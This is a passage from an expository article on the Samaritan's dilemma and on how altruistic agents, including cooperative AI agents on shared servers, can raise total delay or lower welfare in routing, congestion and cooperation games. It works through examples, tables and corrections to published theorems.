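An agent that expects help may also change what it does before the help arrives. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out what Buchanan called the active version. Each cell below gives the Samaritan's ranking of the outcome and then the recipient's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

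| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritan helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Samaritan does not help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help no matter what the recipient does. The recipient can rely on this help, and so works less than they would without it.

This matrix does not show a loss from helping, although people often cite the dilemma as proof that generosity backfires. Both parties rank the exploited outcome (3, 4) above the one in which the Samaritan refuses to help and the recipient works (2, 2). The Samaritan only misses the outcome it likes best. The numbers are rankings, so their sum does not measure total welfare.

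Buchanan worried that Samaritans get stuck helping people who make no effort. According to an article in ProMarket, his Samaritan helps in order to get the recipient to make an effort, and takes no satisfaction in giving for its own sake. The Samaritan can escape the dilemma by refusing help for a time and tolerating the recipient's suffering until the recipient starts to work. Buchanan called this strategic courage and doubted that modern people had enough of it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* analyses a version in which the Samaritan is explicitly altruistic but dislikes helping someone who doesn't reciprocate. In that model, the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, and more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. An agent that always yields is the extreme case, because it is designed never to refuse.

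When agents interact over two periods instead of one, exploiting an altruist can leave the whole group worse off. The economist Gary Becker's "rotten-kid theorem" says that an altruistic family member leads even selfish members to act efficiently for the family as a whole, but his model has only one period. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended it to two and showed that parental altruism can then cause inefficiency. In the working-paper version, they explain that children consume too much early on because this brings them larger transfers later. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, had found similar free riding between any two agents with overlapping concerns, including a social bureau and its client.

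A small example shows where the waste comes from. Two agents each have 16 credits to spend on a machine over two days. An agent's benefit each day is the base-2 logarithm of the credits it spends that day, so doubling its spending adds one unit of benefit. If both agents are self-interested, each spends 8 credits a day and gets 3 units a day, for a combined total of 12 units over the two days.

A cooperative agent now replaces one of them. It spends 8 credits on the first day and, on the second, tops the other agent up until both have the same amount. A saved credit is then worth only half a credit to the self-interested agent, because saving it shrinks the top-up. The self-interested agent therefore spends 12 credits on the first day, leaving 4 for the second. The cooperative agent gives it 2, and each spends 6. The total is about 11.75, or 2% below the baseline, although both agents started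 with the same resources and neither needed help.

The outcome also depends on when the cooperative agent gives. If it had handed over the same 2 credits at the start and ruled out any more, the total would have been about 11.95, and both agents would have done better than with the late gift. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, shows how the two theories conflict on timing when there is one altruist and any number of selfish agents. According to the rotten-kid theorem, the altruist can get her best outcome only by moving after the selfish agents, whereas the Samaritan's dilemma implies that she must move before them.

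Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's own effort. In his example, a subsistence farmer who works four hours a day cuts back to two when given more food than the household lacks. The same farmer works eight hours when given equipment and training that make more land worth farming. In data on Philippine households, transfers went with shorter working hours overall, but with longer hours among people who already worked a great deal. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that always yields its machine time gives others less reason to plan their own use, while one that shares information about when the machine is free may give them more.

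### What happens when agents copy what pays

In models from evolutionary game theory, agents copy others who are doing well rather than calculating what to do, so successful behaviour spreads. There is some reason to apply these models to AI agents that learn in other ways, because *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* argues that mechanisms that align individual and group incentives through payoffs should work however the agents learn.

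In *To clean or not to clean*, Feigel and Morozov (2026) model equipment that people use one after another, as in a gym, and suggest that malware in shared digital storage poses a similar problem. Altruists clean the equipment after use, which protects the next person, while selfish users clean it before use to protect themselves. Cheaters never clean, and a few dutiful users clean both before and after. People copy behaviour that benefits the person doing it, but social pressure also pushes them towards whatever reduces infections.

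A population of only altruists is stable in this model as long as the share of cheaters who enter it stays below a threshold. When cleaning is costly, the threshold is roughly 1/(4k − 1), where k is the cost of cleaning relative to the strength of social pressure. For k = 4, it is about 7%. Lowering the cost of cleaning raises the threshold, but harsher consequences of infection do not, because altruists and cheaters run the same risk of catching something from the equipment.

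The paper tracks which behaviours survive, not total welfare, but its payoffs can be used to compare welfare across populations. If we leave out social pressure and assume that half of all users arrive infected, that cleaning lowers a user's payoff by 4 and that an infection lowers it by 20, self-interested users all clean before use and lose 4 each. Altruists who join them clean after use and also lose 4, but they risk infection from equipment that self-interested users left dirty. Their cleaning is largely wasted on people who would have cleaned anyway. Once altruists exceed 20% of users, the equipment is clean often enough that some self-interested users stop cleaning. The average loss rises to 4.8 with 20% altruists, peaks at about 5.7 with 43%, and returns to 4 only when everyone is an altruist.

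*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from adding AI agents to a human population that plays the donation game. The "Samaritan" AI gives to everyone and never changes its strategy. Each human occasionally compares payoffs with another agent, human or AI, and may copy it. The intensity of selection, s, measures how strongly the payoff difference affects that decision. At s = 0 copying is random, and at high values people copy almost only those who earn more.

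Samaritans can spread giving among humans because they are a permanent supply of givers to copy. They don't change the incentive to refuse. A human who refuses gets a payoff exactly c higher than one who gives, however many Samaritans there are, because Samaritans treat both alike. In a very large population where everyone can meet everyone, all humans end up giving if the Samaritans' share is above 1 − e^(−sc). This threshold follows from the paper's general condition; the simplified formula printed after it contains an algebra error. With c = 1, the required share is about 10% when s = 0.1, 63% when s = 1 and over 99% when s = 5. At s = 1, a population with 10% Samaritans would settle with only about 6% of humans giving.

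Booker and colleagues found that Samaritans promote cooperation best where people respond weakly to payoffs, while AI agents that give only to givers do better where people respond strongly. Samaritans showed a similar pattern in simulations on a grid of 2,500 agents and on networks with a few highly connected members.

The result depends on people copying AI agents as readily as they copy one another. This is doubtful, because people tend to cooperate less with machines than with humans, as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* notes. If nobody copied the AI agents, human giving would die out in this model at any share of Samaritans below 100%. The Samaritans would still raise total welfare, but only through their own gifts.

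The outcome measured is also human cooperation, which tracks welfare in the donation game but not in a valley. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, if AI yielders made up 20% of the population and their example persuaded another 20% to yield, human cooperation would rise but average welfare would fall from 17.3 to 16.1.

All of these calculations hold the number of unconditional yielders fixed or let only the humans around them adapt. But users may abandon an assistant that keeps losing out. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose and prompt AI assistants and tend to copy users whose assistants perform better. If users did this in the valley game, where a yielder always earns less than a taker, the number of yielders would fall and welfare would rise back towards 20. In the game with the unused slot, users would stop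 switching once 40% of assistants yielded, which is the same outcome as when every agent is selfish. The harm would therefore last only if something kept the yielders in place despite their poor results, such as a default setting that few users change or a rule that requires every assistant to yield.

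## Shared roads, servers and other congested resources with several options

When agents have only two possible actions, altruists do no harm as long as total welfare is hill-shaped. This rule no longer holds when agents have three or more options, as drivers and computing jobs often do. In the standard traffic model, total delay is bowl-shaped, which is equivalent to hill-shaped welfare, yet altruists can still increase the delay by half. Their effect depends largely on which routes each kind of agent may use and how the routes connect.

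### What an altruist minimises

In these models, very many small agents cross a network from one starting point to one destination. Each link, such as a road, server or queue, has its own delay function ℓ(x), where x is the traffic on that link. The total delay for all agents is the sum of x·ℓ(x) over all links.

As before, a self-interested agent counts only the delay ℓ(x), while an altruist counts ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x). Economists call this sum the link's marginal cost because it is the rate at which total delay rises as traffic joins the link. The two measures are equal on a link with constant delay. On a link with delay x^d, the marginal cost is (1 + d)x^d, so an altruist treats the delay as 1 + d times its actual value.

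The simplest example is Pigou's network, a building block in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026). One unit of traffic chooses between a road with delay x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and a road with a constant delay of 1. Self-interested drivers all take the first road, which is never slower than the second, and the total delay is 1. An altruist also counts the delay it adds for others, so it treats the first road's delay as 2x and leaves whenever more than half the traffic is there. If 25% of drivers are altruists, they all move to the second road and total delay falls to about 0.81. At 50% it reaches 0.75, the lowest possible. The all-selfish total is 4/3 of this minimum, and this ratio, called the price of anarchy, is no higher in any other network with linear delays.

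In this model, a population of only altruists always reaches the optimum if the delay functions are convex. Whenever extra traffic would add more to total delay on one route in use than on another, altruists shift traffic from the first to the second, and they continue until no such shift would lower the total. Total delay is also convex, so it has no other local minimum where they could get stuck, as altruists can in a valley-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma.

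### Three links, one of them closed to altruists

Altruism can do harm when only some of the agents are altruists. Brown constructed a family of three-link networks to show how large the harm can be, and Hill and Brown give a version with two units of traffic. Half of the drivers can use only links 1 and 2. Only these drivers may become altruists, and the restriction applies whether or not they do.

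| Link | Delay | Marginal cost | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + d | 1 + d | everyone |
| 2 | x^d | (1 + d)x^d | everyone |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | only the unrestricted half |

If everyone is self-interested, the restricted half takes link 2, which has a delay of 1 when it carries one unit. The other half takes link 3, also with a delay of 1, so the total cost is 2. If the restricted half are altruists instead, they see a marginal cost of 1 + d on link 2, the same as on link 1, so they are willing to move to link 1. As they leave, link 2 becomes slightly faster than link 3, and self-interested drivers switch to it until it carries one unit again. The altruists now have a delay of 1 + d and the self-interested drivers a delay of 1, for a total cost of 2 + d.

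The altruists are indifferent here, so the good outcome is an equilibrium too. With d = 1, lowering link 1's delay from 2 to 1.9 removes the tie. Link 2 must still carry exactly one unit at equilibrium. If it carried less, all the self-interested drivers would use it, and they alone would bring it up to one unit. If it carried more, they would all leave, and there are too few altruists to keep it above one unit. At that load, link 2's marginal cost is 2, so every altruist prefers link 1. The only equilibrium therefore has a total cost of 2.9, 45% above the all-selfish baseline.

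Each altruist moves from link 2 to link 1 because, if everyone else keeps their current route, the move adds 0.9 to its own delay and saves the others 1, a net gain of 0.1. But a self-interested driver then moves from link 3 to take its place on link 2, and the saving disappears. This leaves the altruist 0.9 worse off and nobody better off.

The altruists also had almost no room to lower the total. A controller directing every driver under the same restrictions could lower it only to 1.9975, and the self-interested drivers were already within about 0.1% of that.

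This could not happen with two options, because self-interested agents could respond to altruists only by reversing their moves, which at worst cancels the altruists' effect. With three options, altruists move from link 2 to link 1, and self-interested drivers move from link 3 to link 2. Together, these moves shift traffic from link 3, where the delay is 1, to link 1, where it is 1.9, a change no altruist would choose.

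Here even the first altruist causes harm, whereas in the valley-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma it takes a large group of altruists to do so. The next table uses the same three links and varies the altruists' share of the two units. The baseline rises in the lower rows because the self-interested replacements are also barred from link 3.

| Altruists' share | All-selfish total | Mixed total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
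| 10% | 2.00 | 2.18 | +9% |
| 25% | 2.00 | 2.45 | +23% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.90 | +45% |
| 60% | 2.24 | 2.90 | +29% |
| 75% | 2.75 | 2.90 | +5% |
| 90% | 3.44 | 2.90 | −16% |
| 100% | 3.80 | 2.90 | −24% |

Once altruists make up more than about 79% of the traffic, there are too few self-interested drivers to cancel out the good they do.

### How large the loss can be

Brown derived a limit on the harm for series-parallel networks. A series-parallel network is either a single link or a combination of smaller series-parallel networks, joined end to end or side by side. If the delays are polynomials of degree at most d, the perversity index is

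1 + d × min(share of self-interested drivers, share of altruists).

With linear delays and an even split, the limit is 1.5 times the delay in the all-selfish baseline. The three-link network reaches this limit when link 1's delay is 2. For any other split, a similar network reaches the limit for that split.

The limit peaks at an even split because the harm requires both altruists who give up a good route and self-interested drivers who fill the space. With few altruists, few drivers take the slow route. If most drivers are altruists, much of the space they give up stays free and their sacrifice does some good.

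The proof has one half for each case. Let Λ be the delay that every driver has in the all-selfish baseline. A lemma establishes that self-interested drivers do no worse than Λ in the mixed population. Altruists still have some route available with a delay of at most Λ, and its marginal cost is at most (1 + d)Λ. They choose the route with the lowest marginal cost, and a route's delay is never more than its marginal cost, so their delay is at most (1 + d)Λ as well. If a share a of drivers are altruists, the average delay is then at most

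(1 − a)Λ + a(1 + d)Λ = (1 + ad)Λ.

The other half covers populations with few self-interested drivers. Because total cost is convex, the increase over the baseline is at most the sum, over all routes, of each route's change in traffic times its marginal cost in the mixed outcome. The altruists' route changes cannot add to this sum, since altruists already take the routes with the lowest marginal cost. Each self-interested driver's route change adds at most dΛ.

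Brown takes the lemma from *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (Sekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for networks where both kinds of driver can use every route. It can fail when access is unequal. For instance, if self-interested drivers are confined to one road, altruists who move onto that road slow them down. The proof is therefore incomplete for networks with unequal access, which the theorem also covers. The three-link example can be checked by hand and shows that losses of 50% do occur, but some other network with unequal access might have larger losses.

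With linear delays, mixed traffic can end up further from the optimum than all-selfish traffic ever does. All-selfish traffic has at most 4/3 times the optimum's total delay, a ratio called the price of anarchy. The limit for mixed traffic is 1.5 times the all-selfish baseline's total delay. Since the optimum's delay is no higher than the baseline's, an outcome at that limit has at least 1.5 times the optimum's delay. The limit exceeds 4/3 when altruists make up between one third and two thirds of the traffic.

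The possible loss is larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. Road planners often model delay as growing with the fourth power of traffic. In that case (d = 4), the limit at an even split is 3, compared with a price of anarchy of about 2.15 when all agents are selfish.

### Braess's paradox and missing combinations

In the three-link example, opening link 3 to the altruists would remove the harm, because they would move there instead of to link 1 and the total would stay at 2. But cooperative agents can cause harm even when they have the same options as everyone else. In Brown and Marden's toll example, all drivers can use the same routes, and total delay still rises from 4 to 5. Hill and Brown redraw this example as a network of five links.

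Again there are two units of traffic. Drivers can cross in two stages, taking e1 (delay x) or e2 (delay 1) in the first and e3 (delay 1) or e4 (delay x) in the second. They can also bypass both stages on a fifth link, e5, which has a delay of 3. All drivers have the same options, and none may combine e2 with e3. The table gives the figures when e1 and e4 each carry one unit.

| Route | Delay | Marginal cost |
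|---|---|---|
| e1 then e3 | 2 | 3 |
| e2 then e4 | 2 | 3 |
| e1 then e4 | 2 | 4 |
| e5 | 3 | 3 |

(In describing the all-selfish outcome, Hill and Brown give the latency of the route through e1 and e4 as 4, which appears to be its marginal cost.)

When everyone is self-interested, half the traffic takes e1 and e3, the other half takes e2 and e4, and total cost is 4. When half the drivers are altruists, the self-interested half can take e1 and e4 while the altruists take e5. The loads on e1 and e4 are unchanged, so the table still applies and nobody wants to switch. Total cost rises to 2 + 3 = 5.

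As in the three-link example, the altruists are indifferent, so a total of 4 is also possible. If e5's delay is 2.9 instead of 3, the altruists strictly prefer e5, and the only possible total is 4.9, which is 22.5% above the baseline.

Braess's paradox explains why the altruists' departure helps nobody. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described how giving self-interested drivers an extra option can slow them all down. Suppose only one unit of traffic crosses the first four links, and drivers may not combine e1 with e4. They split evenly between the other two routes, each with a delay of 1.5. If the combination is then allowed, it takes only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at the current loads, so drivers switch to it until everyone uses it and has a delay of 2.

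These four links therefore have a delay of 2 whether they carry one unit of traffic or two. The altruists move to e5 to make room for the others. The self-interested drivers use that room to switch to the only route through both links that slow down with traffic, and they end up no faster than before.

Allowing drivers to combine e2 with e3 would solve the problem. Altruists would take that route, which has a constant delay of 2, and the total would be 4. As Cheng and Jiang recount, Milchtaich proved in 2006 that Braess's paradox can occur in a network with one origin and one destination only if the network is not series-parallel. The five links form a series-parallel network, but banning one combination of them makes the paradox possible again.

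### When adding altruists is safe

The strongest guarantee is for parallel links, where each route is a single link and all drivers can use every link. Brown and Marden proved that altruism never raises total delay on these networks if the delay functions are convex. The result holds for each network individually, so it is more useful to a designer than a worst-case bound. It also extends to groups of parallel links joined end to end, if drivers can combine the links freely, because each group then works as a separate network.

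Chen and colleagues showed a related result for a finite number of agents that each choose one link with linear delay. If a share α of the agents are altruists, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α), or 1.2 for an even split. Like other bounds on the price of anarchy, this one does not rule out that altruists make the outcome worse in a particular game.

Hill and Brown state a much broader guarantee for any series-parallel network on which all drivers have the same routes and no combination of links is missing, a condition they call "Braess-resistant". According to their theorem, replacing self-interested drivers with altruists never raises total cost on such a network, whatever the share of altruists.

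However, the theorem is not true as stated. Sekar and colleagues had already published an apparent counterexample, in which drivers overestimate the part of a delay that depends on traffic by some factor. With linear delays, a driver who doubles that part chooses exactly as an altruist would. Sekar and colleagues report that when 5% of drivers do so on a series-parallel network with every route open, total delay rises from 62/21 to 591/200, or by about 0.09%.

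This is easy to verify on a network of the same shape with rounder numbers. Forty-five units of traffic can take link A directly or cross in two stages, using B or C and then D or E, in any combination. The last column describes a population with 3 units of altruists, who all take C and then D.

| Link | Delay | Load and delay, all self-interested | Load and delay, with 3 units of altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
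| A | x + 30 | 25 units, 55 | 24 units, 54 |
| B | x | 20 units, 20 | 18 units, 18 |
| C | 35 | unused, 35 | 3 units, 35 |
| D | 2x + 30 | 2.5 units, 35 | 3 units, 36 |
| E | 2x | 17.5 units, 35 | 18 units, 36 |

When all drivers are selfish, each has a delay of 55, and the total is 45 × 55 = 2,475. With three altruists, the 42 self-interested drivers each have a delay of 54 whether they take A or B followed by E, so none of them wants to switch. The altruists' route has a marginal cost of 35 + 42 = 77, while the next best routes, A alone or B followed by D, have a marginal cost of 78, so the altruists don't switch either. Each altruist has a delay of 71, and the total is 42 × 54 + 3 × 71 = 2,481.

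The altruists lose 16 each, or 48 in total, and the other drivers gain 1 each, or 42 in total. Part of Hill and Brown's proof fails on this network. One of their lemmas implies that if the altruists became self-interested, traffic could not fall on any route that self-interested drivers were already using. Here, traffic on the route through B and E falls from 18 to 17.5.

The increase is only 0.24%, which makes the error less important in practice than in theory. Drivers don't always find the fastest route, and this alone can change total delay by more. Cheng and Jiang show that if drivers accept routes up to 1% slower than the fastest, total delay can rise by up to 1% on a series-parallel network. With linear delays, it can rise by roughly 10% in general congestion games. A designer still should not rely on the broad guarantee, since losses may be larger with steeper delays.

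Sekar and colleagues proved a narrower guarantee for this case. With linear delays, altruists never raise total delay if every route has at least one link that no other route uses, or if the network consists of such parts joined end to end. The five-letter network above does not meet this condition. It would meet it without link A, because it would then be two pairs of parallel links joined end to end.

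### Agents that count others' delays more than once

These guarantees apply to altruists, who give a minute of someone else's time the same weight as a minute of their own. An agent that gives others more weight than itself can do harm even on two parallel links that everyone may use.

Sekar and colleagues describe such a case, in which one unit of traffic chooses between a fast road with delay x and a slow road with delay 2.5 + x/4. Self-interested drivers all take the fast road, for a total delay of 1. An altruist does the same, because even with every driver on the fast road, its marginal delay is only 2, compared with 2.5 on the slow road. But a driver who counts the delay it causes others twice assigns the fast road a delay of 3 and moves to the slow road, which adds at least 1.5 to its own delay and saves the others only 1. If 10% of drivers behave like this, total delay rises by about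 6%. The increase peaks at about 9%, when 13% of drivers have moved and any others like them would stay on the fast road.

This is a milder version of unconditional yielding. The agent responds to congestion and eventually stops giving way, but it gives way too soon. A developer could produce such an agent by training it to be considerate with heavy rewards for other users' satisfaction.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) varied this weight in simulated traffic on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. They let simulated human drivers settle into their usual routes, then replaced some of them with autonomous vehicles that learned their routes by trial and error over many simulated days. Each vehicle tried to minimise its own travel time plus β times the extra time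 it caused everyone else. The researchers measured that extra time by rerunning the same day without the vehicle and comparing the results. A vehicle with β = 0 is self-interested, and one with β = 1 is an altruist.

In Ingolstadt, human drivers and autonomous vehicles both had shorter travel times when the autonomous vehicles gave some weight to the delay they caused others than when they were purely self-interested. With self-interested autonomous vehicles making up 40% of traffic, human drivers' travel times rose by 1.7% compared with the period before automation. With some weight on others' delay, the rise was 1.1%. At higher weights, human drivers could gain more, but the autonomous vehicles and traffic as a whole did worse.

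The study does not test for the harm in the three-link and five-link examples, because the human drivers stopped learning once the autonomous vehicles arrived. They kept choosing from the same fixed pattern of routes, so they could not move into space that the autonomous vehicles left free. The losses at high weights must have another cause, such as giving others too much weight or trouble learning from a noisier reward. The benefits at low weights might be smaller if human drivers adapted.

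### Predicting the outcome for a particular network

A developer usually wants to know what will happen in one particular system. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives conditions under which adding altruistic vehicles among self-interested drivers on a given network lowers total cost, raises it or leaves it unchanged. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some networks may not meet any of them.

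They also proved that all equilibria have the same total cost if delay on every link has the form kxⁿ + b, with k greater than 0 and the same n for all links. This includes the formula that traffic engineers commonly use. The result does not cover the three-link and five-link examples, because the ties in them come from links with constant delay. Where the result applies, a designer can calculate a single total cost for the mixed population and compare it with the all-selfish baseline without knowing which equilibrium the traffic will reach. If delays are convex, the figure is also the same when a central controller routes the whole fleet and chooses at the same time as the human drivers, although a controller that anticipates the drivers' responses can achieve a lower total cost.

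### What the conditions would mean for AI agents sharing servers

The same mathematics applies to AI agents that send jobs to shared servers. The discussion below applies the model to these agents but is not evidence of how they behave.

In an example of the three-link network, a company's AI agents and its employees share a server that slows down as more jobs arrive. The company also has a batch queue that is always slow and an overflow server that is always moderately fast but accepts jobs only from employees. An altruistic agent sees that its jobs are slowing down everyone on the shared server, so it sends them to the batch queue. Employees on the overflow server then notice that the shared server is a little faster and move their jobs there. The agents' jobs now take nearly twice as long as before, and the employees' jobs take the same time as before.

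The company may have good reasons to keep the agents off the overflow server, such as cost or security, but it should not then assume that making them altruistic will help. If it gives them access, the model predicts that the harm will disappear, because choosing among single servers with equal access is the parallel-link case. This prediction applies only to altruists, since an agent with a fixed rule to use the batch queue whenever others are waiting would still go there even if it could use the overflow server.

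When a job passes through several stages, the effect of altruists can depend on whether every combination of options is available. For example, an agent might retrieve data from one of two stores and then process it on one of two machines. If either store works with either machine, each stage is a separate set of parallel links, and altruists do no harm. If one store cannot send data to one of the machines, perhaps because they are in different regions, the system may resemble the five-link network. Adding a single service that does both stages also takes the system outside the narrower guarantees, even if all combinations work, though the losses found so far in that case are well under 1%.

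Busy queues are a particular concern because their delays rise steeply. In the simplest textbook queue, where jobs arrive and finish at random, the average delay is 1/(m − x), where x is the rate at which jobs arrive and m is the highest rate the server can handle. An extra job increases the total delay, including its own, by m/(m − x) times the average delay. At half capacity this is twice the average delay, as on a link with delay x. At 90% of capacity it is ten times the average delay, so an altruist would leave for an alternative up to ten times as slow. If other users immediately take its place, almost all of that sacrifice is wasted.

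Before deploying such agents, a developer can therefore check who would take their place on each resource they might give up. If the newcomers would come from an option the agents could have used themselves, an altruistic agent would usually have considered that option first. If they would come from an option closed to the agents, the agents may be giving up their place for no benefit.

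## Whether the bad outcome is stable, and what changes with a few large agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, the largest loss, about 20%, occurs at an equilibrium that any small disturbance would end. If every harmful equilibrium were this fragile, altruistic perversity would matter little in practice, because no real population would stay at one for long. Milchtaich's 2012 paper gives a general reason to suspect that they are. It proves that if everyone in a group gradually becomes more altruistic by the same amount, total payoff can fall only where the equilibrium fails a test of stability.

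### Following an equilibrium as altruism rises

In Milchtaich's model, each agent maximises its own payoff plus r times the payoffs of all the others, and r is the same for everyone. Agents are self-interested if r = 0 and altruistic if r = 1. Suppose the agents at an equilibrium switch one after another to a slightly different action. The equilibrium is stable if, whichever nearby action they switch to, they lose on average, with every switch counting equally. It is "definitely unstable" if they gain on average. The ordinary definition of equilibrium requires only that the first agent to switch does not gain.

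The theorem is about a single equilibrium, followed as r rises. Total payoff never falls if that equilibrium is stable throughout, and never rises if it is definitely unstable throughout.

Milchtaich illustrates both cases with a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price falls as total output Q grows:

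P(Q) = [(Q + 0.4) ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2).

The firms have two equilibria, one with low output and one with high. The table shows what happens when each firm starts giving the other's profit a twentieth of the weight it gives its own. The figures come from solving Milchtaich's formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Equilibrium | Output per firm, r = 0 | Output per firm, r = 0.05 | Profit per firm, r = 0 | Profit per firm, r = 0.05 |
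|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low output (stable) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.159 | 0.268 |
| High output (unstable) | 3.9 | 13.4 | 0.050 | 0.015 |

The same small amount of altruism raises profit by about 70% at one equilibrium and lowers it by about 70% at the other. In both cases, concern for the rival makes a firm want to produce less at any given level of the rival's output. Near the low-output equilibrium, a firm responds to a cut by its rival with a smaller cut, so the cuts shrink and the firms settle at a slightly lower output. Near the high-output equilibrium, a firm responds with a larger cut, so the cuts keep growing.

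If firms producing 3.9 each became slightly altruistic, they would therefore keep cutting output until they reached the low-output equilibrium, where they earn more than five times as much as before. They would not move up to 13.4. The unstable equilibrium is a threshold, and firms that produce less than this drift down to the good outcome. Altruism raises the threshold, which makes the good outcome easier to reach, even though profit at the threshold is lower.

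The valley-shaped Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way. In two-action games, Milchtaich's test depends on the sign of δ, the coefficient that also determines whether welfare is a hill or a valley. If δ is negative, shared altruism never lowers the payoff at a symmetric equilibrium, where all agents follow the same rule. If δ is positive, an equilibrium where some agents yield and others take is unstable. It lies at the share of yielders, u, for which

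(S − P) + r(T − P) + (1 + r)δu = 0.

With payoffs of 21, 1, 22 and 20, this gives u = (19 − 2r)/(18 + 18r).

| Weight on the other's payoff (r) | Share who yield at the unstable equilibrium | Average welfare there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 21 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 47% | 16.0 |

Welfare in the table falls as altruism (r) rises, but more altruism still helps this population because it lowers the share of agents that must already be yielding for the rest to follow. Above that threshold, agents move towards universal yielding, and below it they move towards universal taking. The threshold is 86% with r = 0.2 and about 47% with r = 1.

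### When learning agents settle on a worse outcome

Milchtaich's test depends only on incentives, not on how agents adjust their behaviour over time. The paper warns that some ways of adjusting can lead a population to an equilibrium that fails the test, where altruism can do harm.

The warning concerns the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which an action becomes more common when it has a higher payoff than average. The example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The rows and columns below list the same three actions, and each cell gives the payoff to the agent that chose the row.

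| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The population converges to a single equilibrium from any starting mixture of all three actions. According to the paper's formula, the average payoff there is 0.069 when everyone is self-interested and 0.038 when r = 0.4, a fall of 45%. This equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable by Milchtaich's test, so the theorem does not apply to it.

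Such cases can arise only with three or more actions, because with two actions the replicator dynamics and Milchtaich's test agree, apart from borderline cases. They also depend on how the agents learn. In a population where a strategy survives only if no new strategy can invade it, every surviving strategy passes the test. A designer therefore needs to know how the agents learn before dismissing a harmful equilibrium as unstable.

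### Mixed populations fall outside the theorem

The assumption that everyone is equally altruistic is a more serious limit. Milchtaich varies r between groups, but every member of a group has the same r. The theorem therefore does not cover mixed populations, such as cooperative AI agents among self-interested users. In such populations, a harmful equilibrium can be stable under small disturbances, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 60% altruists, or be the only equilibrium, as on the three-link network.

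The five-link network separates the effect of altruism from the effect of mixing. Two units of traffic cross it, the same routes are open to everyone, and the bypass has a delay of 2.9.

| Population | Total delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone self-interested | 4 |
| Everyone half altruistic (r = 0.5) | 4 |
| Everyone fully altruistic (r = 1) | 3.995 |
| Half fully altruistic, half self-interested | 4.9 |

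The second and fourth populations have the same average altruism, but only the mixed one does worse than the all-selfish baseline. This fits a general result in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021). When very many small agents share the same routes and the same r, raising r never increases total delay if each link's delay and marginal cost rise with traffic. The theorem doesn't cover the five-link network, because some of its links have constant delay, but the network shows the same pattern. The harm on this network comes from selfish drivers using the room that altruists leave, which cannot happen if everyone has the same aim.

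### A stag hunt that looks harmful without any altruists

Milchtaich's theorem compares each equilibrium with the one it developed from. Hill and colleagues' perversity index for two-action games compares the worst mixed equilibrium with the best all-selfish one, so it can be 0.5 in a stag hunt with no altruists.

Adding altruists barely changes the index, whatever effect they have on welfare. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, self-interested agents get 4 each if they all yield and 2 each if they all take. If a fraction u of the population yields, average welfare is 3u² − u + 2, which is lowest, at about 1.92, when u is one sixth. Once altruists make up at least a sixth of the population, the state in which one sixth yields is also an equilibrium, and the index falls from 0.5 to 0.48.

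Altruists lower welfare by at most 4% compared with universal taking, although an index of 0.48 could be read as a cut of more than half. If altruists who yield join a population of takers, they do harm only while they make up less than a third of it. Above two thirds, they make yielding worthwhile for self-interested agents too, and average welfare doubles from 2 to 4. The index does not reflect this improvement because universal taking remains an equilibrium.

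Since both all-selfish outcomes survive small disturbances, the sensible baseline is the one the population was in before the altruists arrived.

### How a few equally altruistic agents get stuck

With only a few agents, altruism can do lasting harm even if they are all equally altruistic. Suppose ten teams can each use either of two software licences, one costing 1 and the other 19, and the teams using each licence split its cost equally. This example is adapted from Chen and colleagues (2011).

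If all ten teams share the expensive licence, each pays 1.9. A self-interested team would switch to the cheap one and pay 1, saving 0.9. The others would do the same, and the total would fall from 19 to 1. But when the first team leaves, the other nine must cover the full 19, so together they pay 1.9 more. A team that gives others' costs half the weight of its own counts this as 0.95, which is more than the 0.9 it would save, so it stays. All ten teams reason in the same way, so none of them switches and the total remains 19.

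This equilibrium is strict because any team that switched on its own would do worse by its own aim. It is consistent with Milchtaich's 2012 theorem, which describes how an existing equilibrium changes as altruism rises. Self-interested teams have no equilibrium at the expensive licence. One appears only when r reaches about 0.47, and raising altruism further leaves the cost unchanged, as the theorem allows. So even when all teams are equally altruistic, the theorem doesn't rule out lasting harm from equilibria that altruism creates.

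Chen and colleagues proved that in cost-sharing games like this one, the worst equilibrium can cost up to n/(1 − α) times the minimum, where n is the number of agents and α is their common level of altruism, the same measure as r. This bound is n for self-interested agents and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

### From 2.5 to 3 in linear congestion games

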